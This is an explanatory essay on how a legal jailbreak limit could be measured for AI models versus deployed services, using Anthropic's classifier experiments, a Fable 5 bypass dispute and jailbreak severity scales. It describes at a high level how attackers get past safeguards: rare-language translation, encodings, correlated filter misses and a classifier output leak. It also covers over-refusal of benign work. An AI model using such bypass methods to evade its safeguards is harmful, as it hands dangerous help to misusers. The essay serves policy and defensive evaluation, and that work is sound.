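# Should a legal limit on jailbreaks apply to the AI model or to the deployed system?

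## What a jailbreak limit could measure

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a power company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to comply with such a request anyway. One of the best-known early jailbreaks, "Do Anything Now", was a block of text that users could paste around almost any question, including ones about hacking, weapons or prohibited sexual content. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives it as an example of a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across many forbidden requests. Other jailbreaks work on only one request or a few.

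So far no developer has shown a model that resists all jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A law that demanded zero jailbreaks would therefore be very hard for any current product to meet. A more practical limit would cap how often an AI's safeguards may fail, or set a minimum for the effort needed to defeat them. But a commercial service surrounds its model with several other defences, so a limit could apply to the model alone, to the model plus its filters, or to everything the company does to keep misusers out.

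### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a commercial AI service for a working method for producing a toxin. The service's defences can start before he types anything. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for government-issued ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that uses a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, plus a business registration number for organisations. Anthropic makes this check only in some cases, for instance when a user tries to use certain capabilities.

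An input classifier then checks his question. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that looks for dangerous content and blocks it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper, describes a pair of them, one that checks the incoming prompt and one that checks the answer while the model is still writing it. If the input classifier lets the question through, the model itself may refuse because it was trained to. If the model starts to answer, the output classifier can still cut the text off.

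Real products are less orderly than this sequence. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question, because attackers had learned to make the model answer in code words that look innocent on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals and pause the answer while a second system checks it.

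If a jailbreak succeeds, the service still has a log of the answer. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. It also has a team that fixes newly found jailbreaks. OpenAI relies on these later steps in its reasoning about biological weapons. It is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many stages.

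The three possible units of a legal limit cut this path at different places.

| Unit | Begins | Ends | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | when the prompt reaches the model | when the model has refused or written its answer | classifiers, identity checks, review, bans |
| The product with filters | when the request reaches the first classifier | when the answer reaches the user or a filter blocks it | identity checks, review across requests, bans |
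| The whole service | when someone opens an account | when the company bans the account or repairs the flaw | misuse that the company never notices |

The model and the deployed system can be hard to separate. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal setting, which the service switches on for accounts it flags as high-risk. Because account monitoring determines which setting is active, anyone testing "the model alone" has to decide which one to test. Access programmes for vetted biologists and security researchers raise a similar problem for the deployed system, since these customers use the same model behind looser filters. A legal limit would have to specify which product it covers.

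### What goes into a rate

The most familiar measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that obtain the forbidden help. A law might require this rate to stay below 5%. The rate depends on choices about what counts as a success, which requests to include, how many times to try each one, and what to test.

The numerator, the number of successful attacks, depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three small open models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when a keyword search counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when another AI model scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. The attack would therefore exceed a 5% cap under the first method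 but not the second. The researchers also looked at 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The denominator is just as soft. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" misleads, because testers usually count goals and not attacks: a forbidden request counts as lost if any try at it gets through. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

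1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 tries and 98% in 392. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one jailbreak method was allowed 392 sampled answers per request and its rival was allowed one. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect without a jailbreak. They gave Llama 2, an old open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. According to an AI judge, none succeeded when the model answered once, but half did when it answered each request 100 times. The 50% is only a rough figure, because some of those answers were incoherent and the researchers had not validated the judge. Still, a cap clearly limits very little unless it specifies the number of tries.

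A jailbreak score also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of "harmful" prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps, so a model could score as jailbroken for giving harmless advice. OpenAI's fixed test set consists of attacks that other AI models wrote specifically to beat earlier GPT models. On the high-risk biology part, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that the low scores do not represent ordinary traffic, which seems right. A regulator who used the same set would have to say which past models it was built to defeat.

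The result also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the deployed system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, which means that 8.5% worked. According to the system card, OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the main model without its production safeguards. On this set, Astra would fail a 5% cap that applied to the model alone. Whether the product with filters would pass can't be calculated from the 8.5% figure and requires a separate measurement. Developers and outside testers have made some measurements of that kind.

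*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the US advocacy group ARI, calculates that five layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 0.001%, "assuming independence". The result depends on that assumption, and an attack phrased in an encoding that the model can read but a weak filter cannot may get past several filters at once. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated, which suggests that it does not assume those failures are independent.

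Each added layer therefore changes the fraction, and a test of the model alone misses these changes. A harmful answer that the output classifier cuts off never reaches the user, so it drops out of the numerator. Account monitoring limits how many times an attacker can try. If a company bans him after ten tries, the 1% attack from the formula above succeeds about 10% of the time instead of 60%. He can open another account, so the result also depends on how good the identity check is.

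### Hours and money

A limit could also measure effort, for example by requiring that an expert need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, but over 7 hours and a new technique on the later one. The time required is more meaningful than a percentage because it gives some idea of who could jailbreak the system.

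The measure still depends on how strictly the tester defines "universal". Cunningham and colleagues use the word for a technique that defeats the safeguards on most of the target questions in one field. They tested eight questions and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack answered more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Their headline claim that no attack succeeded uses a much stricter standard. To succeed, an attack had to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's, so one that answered only six would not contradict the claim.

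The hours needed to find a jailbreak also depend on the subject and the attacker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK institute, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In one of the Anthropic tests, participants in the paid programme found no jailbreak that drew out answers to every question at close to full detail, while expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools. Attack methods also improve, so an unchanged product could meet a limit set in hours in January and fail it in March. CNAS describes a technique that the UK institute developed in February 2026 for attacking models using only their visible responses, and notes that in April the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

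Cunningham and colleagues correct for unequal testing effort by dividing the number of vulnerabilities found by the number of queries sent. Their older system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the newer one had 2 in 226,000. The correction is sensible, but two vulnerabilities are a weak basis for a legal threshold.

The last option is a minimum cost, in money, to find a universal jailbreak. This fits how security people think, since ARI describes the aim of security as making attacks difficult, expensive and risky because nobody can make them impossible. Cost is probably also the measure best suited to the whole service, because banned accounts and forged documents cost an attacker money, which a test of the model alone can't count. But the evidence is poor. The nearest figure is OpenAI's estimate that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent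 of 200,000 GPU-hours on an older Nvidia chip. That covers only the computing for the model under attack. The company's attackers could also see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, which outsiders cannot. The figure is also a total for that search and doesn't give the cost in money of any single jailbreak.

### Refusing everything

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and experts could not break it in any number of hours, but it would be useless. A limit on jailbreaks alone encourages safeguards that block more requests, at the expense of people whose requests are harmless. Blocks on harmless requests are known as false refusals.

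This happens in practice, at least in a mild form. OpenAI says some of the higher jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%.

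A law could pair the jailbreak limit with a ceiling on false refusals, but a false-refusal rate has the same weaknesses as a jailbreak rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest filters would block 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for the previous generation. Most everyday traffic presumably has nothing to do with pathogens, so a filter could turn away a large share of working virologists and still block only a tiny percentage of all requests. SecureBio's 5% and Anthropic's 0.05% come from different products and different populations of requests.

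### No agreed number yet

No law in force appears to set a numeric jailbreak limit for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). China comes closest, with numeric thresholds in its test for generative AI services. The industry has no shared scale for rating jailbreaks either. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working with other companies to define one. CNAS proposes four criteria, without numeric thresholds, for the US government to judge each jailbreak: how many kinds of request it gets the model to answer, whether it keeps working through long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the released content is, and how many people can reproduce it.

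If a legislature set a numerical limit, the choice between applying it to the model or to the deployed system would depend partly on what anyone can test and what the limit leads developers to do. The same questions arise in other regulation, from export orders to truck engines. A laboratory can run the model alone and repeat the test a year later, whereas a service's decision to ban a user depends on how a live account has behaved over time. Developers would get no credit for spending on classifiers if the limit covered only the model, but they could leave the model itself weak if it covered only the service.

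A jailbreak limit could also place duties on deployers, the companies that offer products built on a model, often one that someone else trained. Many deployers reach the model through a programming interface (API). OpenAI lets its API customers attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application. If the limit covered the whole service, someone would have to decide whether the identifier stays optional.

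## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic split the release because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both products because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them. No written limit on jailbreaks applied, but the government in effect enforced one and had to choose what to apply it to.

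### From Amazon's report to the new filter

Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and officials did not object, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House himself, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

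The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Programmers ask for that all the time, and a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, without explaining the threat. The government's letter followed at 5:21 p.m. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's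 own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says it knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government first approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the set included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

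### Which unit the government acted on

The complaint was that Fable 5, the product with filters, had given help that its safeguards should have blocked. Nobody appears to have reported a bypass of Mythos 5, whose partners presumably had little need for one.

The directive nevertheless covered both, most likely because officials saw the underlying model as the danger. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. The official said anything at or above that level would need to go through the administration. That threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of how good its filters are.

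But the directive restricted users by nationality, so under its terms any American could have kept using either product. Such a ban can only work at the level of the whole service, through identity checks, which Anthropic makes only in some cases. The restriction therefore led to a shutdown for all users.

The restrictions ended first for Mythos 5, even though it had weaker safeguards, apparently because the government had approved the organisations that would use it. For Fable 5, which anyone can use, Anthropic repaired the filters. Anthropic did not describe retraining the model in either case.

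One good reason to apply the limit to the model is that if Fable 5's filters fail badly, the user is using something close to Mythos 5. A rule based only on product names would let a developer put a weak filter on a dangerous model and sell it as a different product. But a rule for the model alone also restricts customers like the Glasswing partners, who were using the model to find flaws in order to fix them. It would also have disregarded Anthropic's new classifier, the repair that accompanied Fable 5's return.

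A numeric jailbreak limit would run into the same problem. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably get the same score with the outside filters off, but with the filters on, Mythos 5 would do much worse on any list of forbidden requests written for Fable 5. Yet many of those requests are legitimate when a Glasswing partner makes them. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic puts penetration testing and exploit development in a class it calls "high-risk dual use", where legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It plans to block that class in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. A test of the two products would therefore need a different list of forbidden requests for each.

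The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary gives no success rate, number of attempts or description of the attacks. If the summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the department's order.

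The order also affected companies that had built products on Fable 5 and could not change its filters. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check their staff's direct logins and every internal tool, sales platform or autonomous agent that called the model through the API. A company could breach the controls if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5. The firm also told clients to check model aliases and fallback settings, which might connect a system to a restricted model without anyone choosing it.

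### The repair and the fallback model

The new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports 99.9%, which Anthropic's post does not support. The difference would matter under a numeric limit, because a filter that stops 99% of attacks lets through ten times as many as one that stops 99.9%. Both figures cover only one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch, so they don't show how well the product would block the next one.

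But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would slip past, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and some security professionals complained that it stopped routine defensive work.

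When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This makes the 99% figure harder to interpret. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests using Amazon's technique. By Anthropic's figure, the classifier blocks more than 990 of them, which then go to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop it, the tester may still get much of what he asked for. The attack success rate would be under 1% if he counted only Fable 5's answers, and possibly far higher if he also counted Opus 4.8's.

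Anthropic could fairly reply that anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly, so rerouting requests to it gives an attacker nothing new. That is a good reason not to worry much about this fallback, but a weaker reason to leave fallback models out of a legal test. If the limit covers the product with its filters, the test should measure what reaches the user. Otherwise, a developer could pass by sending blocked requests to a second model with poor safeguards. Including the fallback seems more coherent, but lawmakers would then have to decide whether an answer still counts as forbidden help when a weaker, freely available model can give it.

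The same choice affects the count of false refusals. A programmer whose harmless debugging request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. If the law counts that as a refusal, Fable 5's wide safety margin seems to cause many false refusals; otherwise, the developer can widen the margin with almost no effect on the count.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic bases its case on a comparison with other models. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also says that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. It concludes that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

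Anthropic had a stake in that result, but others reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. CyberScoop judged that the abilities described in the report were not cutting-edge. Dozens of security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Some export-control experts doubted that the government had the authority to impose the ban.

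The administration saw the same report as evidence of a national security threat, partly because it convinced officials that jailbreaks reaching Mythos's more dangerous abilities were close. This argument has merit, because showing that Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit settles how much harm this jailbreak did but not how much further someone could push the technique. There was also other evidence that people could get past the safeguards. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is consistent with the model card if the institute's jailbreak was not universal by Anthropic's definition.

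The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. On this account, the failure lay partly in the whole service, which includes how quickly a developer repairs a flaw, and a test of the model or its filters could not have detected that part.

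Anthropic objected that the standard was impossible to meet. In its first statement, which Kahn quotes, it said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It later wrote that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. That is a reason not to require zero jailbreaks, but a limit could still allow minor failures if there were a way to identify them.

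While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a way to make that judgement. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for new jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, judge how serious it is and decide when to make it public. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The response would escalate with severity, from patching the flaw to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. CNAS calls all of these "model-level" interventions, although an identity check doesn't change the model.

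This process would have been useful in June. Anthropic tried Amazon's technique on other models over the following two weeks. If officials had done that first, they could have compared the results before deciding on a ban. Officials would still have had to decide how much weight to give the fear of worse future jailbreaks.

### Two scales for grading a jailbreak

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have ("capability gain"), how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could get the technique. The grader adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

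Capability gain matters most, because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw at that time would have rated as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. The grader can raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the risk, such as when the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

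If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would presumably score zero for capability gain and so be graded CJS-0. That may well be the correct grade, but Anthropic wrote the scale just after a dispute in which it had argued that capability gain was what mattered.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a similar scale in November 2026 as version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Amazon and Anthropic are both members, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, that combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

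| | CJS draft | Jailbreak Rating Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | capability gain; breadth of gain | capability gain; capability scope |
| How easily he gets it | ease of weaponisation; discoverability | ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Zero for capability gain | nothing beyond the tools he already has | nothing beyond existing models and tools |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 3: abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
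| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | low to critical |

The two scales for capability gain start at the same point but define the top differently. Anthropic's draft defines it by how much the output would help an expert, while the Forum compares the jailbroken product with the same model running without safeguards. To award a three on the Forum's scale, a grader must therefore know what the unprotected model can do, which normally only the developer can find out. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 provides a rough comparison. The grader would also have to decide whether "without safeguards" means only switching off the filters or also undoing the model's training to refuse.

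The top score may be common. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. Complicated jailbreaks can make a model worse at its task, and the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance. More capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss. If the same is true of hacking ability in the strongest models, an advanced jailbreak of a Mythos-class model would often get the top score of three, and urgent cases would have to be distinguished by their scores on the other axes.

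### Why a grade is not a limit

Both scales grade a jailbreak that someone has already found. They help a developer decide what to fix first and could help a government decide whether to step in. But a product may have no graded jailbreaks simply because few people have tried to break it, so a limit on robustness has to describe the whole system, including how it would respond to attacks nobody has reported yet.

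A few weeks after Fable 5 returned, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested it and three other leading models, running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while for the other two the search had passed $14,200 without success. With its new classifier, Fable 5 was therefore one of the two hardest models to break, although the government had restricted it over one disputed jailbreak.

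That result also has limits. FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and describes its accompanying standard as a minimum. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that FAR.AI failed to break, to help with cyberattacks. Still, a legislature could base a threshold on FAR.AI's cost measure, which it could not do with a CJS grade for one jailbreak. It could also use the figures in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the chance that one attempt at chemical misuse succeeds is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A 5% cap on that measure would stop the first model and allow the second.

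A law could try to combine the two by setting a minimum cost for finding a jailbreak of at least CJS-3. Minor bypasses like Amazon's would then not count. But the baseline would shift, because both scales measure capability gain against what attackers can already get elsewhere, including from other companies' models. If one developer released a powerful model with poor safeguards, the same jailbreak of a competitor's product would drop in grade, because attackers could get the same help from the first developer's model. That makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but in a legal limit it would let one developer's poor safeguards loosen the standard for everyone else.

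## Tests of models with and without their filters

A legislature choosing between a limit on the model and a limit on the product would want to know how much their jailbreak success rates can differ. In the clearest published comparison, Anthropic researchers ran one set of jailbreaks in early 2025 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models, with and without outside filters. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters.

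### Anthropic's 2025 experiments

To train the two classifiers that served as filters, the researchers wrote a list of rules, which they call a constitution, about what to allow and block. The rules allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. An AI model then wrote many practice exchanges, including both allowed and forbidden ones.

Anthropic reported in a 2025 post that the test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. According to the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers took ten questions about chemical weapons and combined known jailbreak techniques with translations, ciphers and rewordings. They then discarded any prompt that failed even against a model with no refusal training. To count as a successful jailbreak, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected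 model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

The filters added 23.7% to the computing cost and raised the share of real conversations that the product refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the researchers saw a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. The filters would therefore have caused more refusals in a chemistry tutor built on Claude than in most other products.

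The same paper reports a bug bounty in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an earlier prototype. The company invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part over two months. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The task was to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unsellable. The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from the later system, which this bug bounty did not test.

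One participant did seem to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in how Anthropic had connected the parts of the system. After the output classifier flagged an answer, the system kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing the model and the classifier separately would not have revealed this fault.

Anthropic then put a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and let anyone attack it. According to the company's post, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. It says that in a real service it could have investigated users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and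 fixed the flaws those users found. The demo therefore tested the model with its filters but not the whole service, which might have held out longer.

### The same model under a 5% limit

Suppose a law had capped the attack success rate at 5% and the regulator had used Anthropic's 10,000 prompts. The model would have failed on its own, at 86%, but passed with its filters, at 4.4%, under the same attacks and scoring.

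The product passes by a small margin. An inspector who drew 500 of the prompts at random would expect 22 successful jailbreaks, and the limit would allow 25. Even if the results for different prompts were independent, chance alone would put the product over the limit in roughly one draw in five. A law would need to specify either the number of prompts or the amount of statistical uncertainty allowed.

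The pass also covers only chemical-weapons content, which Anthropic had trained these classifiers to block. On a request for malware, the product would presumably have done little better than the model inside it. A limit on the product therefore has to name the fields it covers. Otherwise, a developer can meet it by filtering only the field that the inspector tests.

To meet a limit on the model, Anthropic would have had to cut the model's own failure rate from 86% to below 5%, whereas under a limit on the product it could have left the model unchanged. A product limit seems reasonable if the aim is to protect the public, since users only use the product and adding classifiers achieved what refusal training had not. But that protection then depends on the classifiers, and a fault like the 128 extra tokens gives attackers access to a model on which most attacks succeed.

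The model's score without filters also depends heavily on where the attacks come from. The researchers ran a random tenth of the bug bounty queries against several versions of the system. About 14% succeeded against the ordinary model, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. So Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in slightly different versions, failed 86% of the time on one set of attacks and 14% of the time on another.

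The lower figure is weak evidence that the model itself resists jailbreaks, because the same queries succeeded only about 16% of the time against a version with no refusal training. The researchers think that participants reworded their questions so heavily to get past the filters that the answers often no longer contained what the judge was checking for. A regulator who collected attacks on the product and reran them on the model would therefore overestimate the model's resistance, and even a model that never refuses anything would pass a 20% cap.

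### The second generation

In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described the version that Anthropic considers ready for production. It adds a first check, called a linear probe, before the new classifier that reads the question and answer together. The probe is a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a danger score while the model is writing. It screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores to decide whether to cut off the answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing because it uses calculations the model has already done. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%.

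Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Earlier versions did have universal jailbreaks by that half-detail standard, so this is a real improvement, but the test covered only one group of attackers and eight questions.

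The improvement in false refusals is less clear. Anthropic's summary gives an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a first-generation system built for comparison, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost far more to run. A law that paired a jailbreak limit with a ceiling on false refusals would have to require both figures from the same version of the product.

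A 5% limit cannot be applied to these robustness results, because they count vulnerabilities per query. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.0005% per query, but most of those attempts were failed steps toward an attack, and an attack that finally works may then work nearly every time.

The probe also makes it harder to say where the model ends and its filters begin. Anthropic trains it on the internal signals of one model and would presumably have to retrain it for another. A tester who asks for "the model without its filters" has to say whether the probe stays on. A company that uses Claude through the API can add its own filters for questions and answers, but it can't see Claude's internal signals, so it depends on Anthropic for the probe.

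### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

A regulator with test results for each layer might try to calculate the product's score from them, as ARI does with its five layers. For example, if two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack gets past both 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and the product easily meets a 5% limit.

If the failures are not independent, the share of attacks that both filters miss is

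p·q + ρ·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When ρ is 0, this is the simple product. When ρ is 0.5, the two 10% filters together miss 5.5% and the product fails. When ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same attacks, and the second filter adds nothing. Separate tests of the two filters would give the same 10% in all three cases. To learn ρ, someone has to run the same attacks against both filters.

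Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts from most to least suspicious. The rankings from two separate classifiers of different sizes agreed more closely than those from the probe and the larger classifier. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe uses far less compute. The overlap between layers therefore varies from pair to pair, and adding a layer that works differently can help more than adding a stronger copy of an existing one.

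The correlation also changes with the attacker, who will look for attacks that defeat every layer at once. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that one attack did worse than another against a bare model but succeeded on 71% of requests against the filtered system, where the other succeeded on none. A regulator who tested the filtered system only with the attacks that did best against the bare model would have given it a perfect score.

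The 2025 paper relies on the same kind of assumption when it estimates how the filters would affect a real weapons project. In its example, an attacker needs help with a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each. The chance of getting answers to all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, but only if success on each step is independent of success on the others. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker who gets through the first step will probably get through the rest, so his chance of getting all ten answers stays much closer to 60%. The paper presents the calculation as an illustration. It also explains why testers care so much about whether a jailbreak is universal.

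### FAR.AI's leaderboard and Minimal Standard

Anthropic tested its own product, while FAR.AI had to work from outside. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 1,000 random attacks from 67 building blocks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand.

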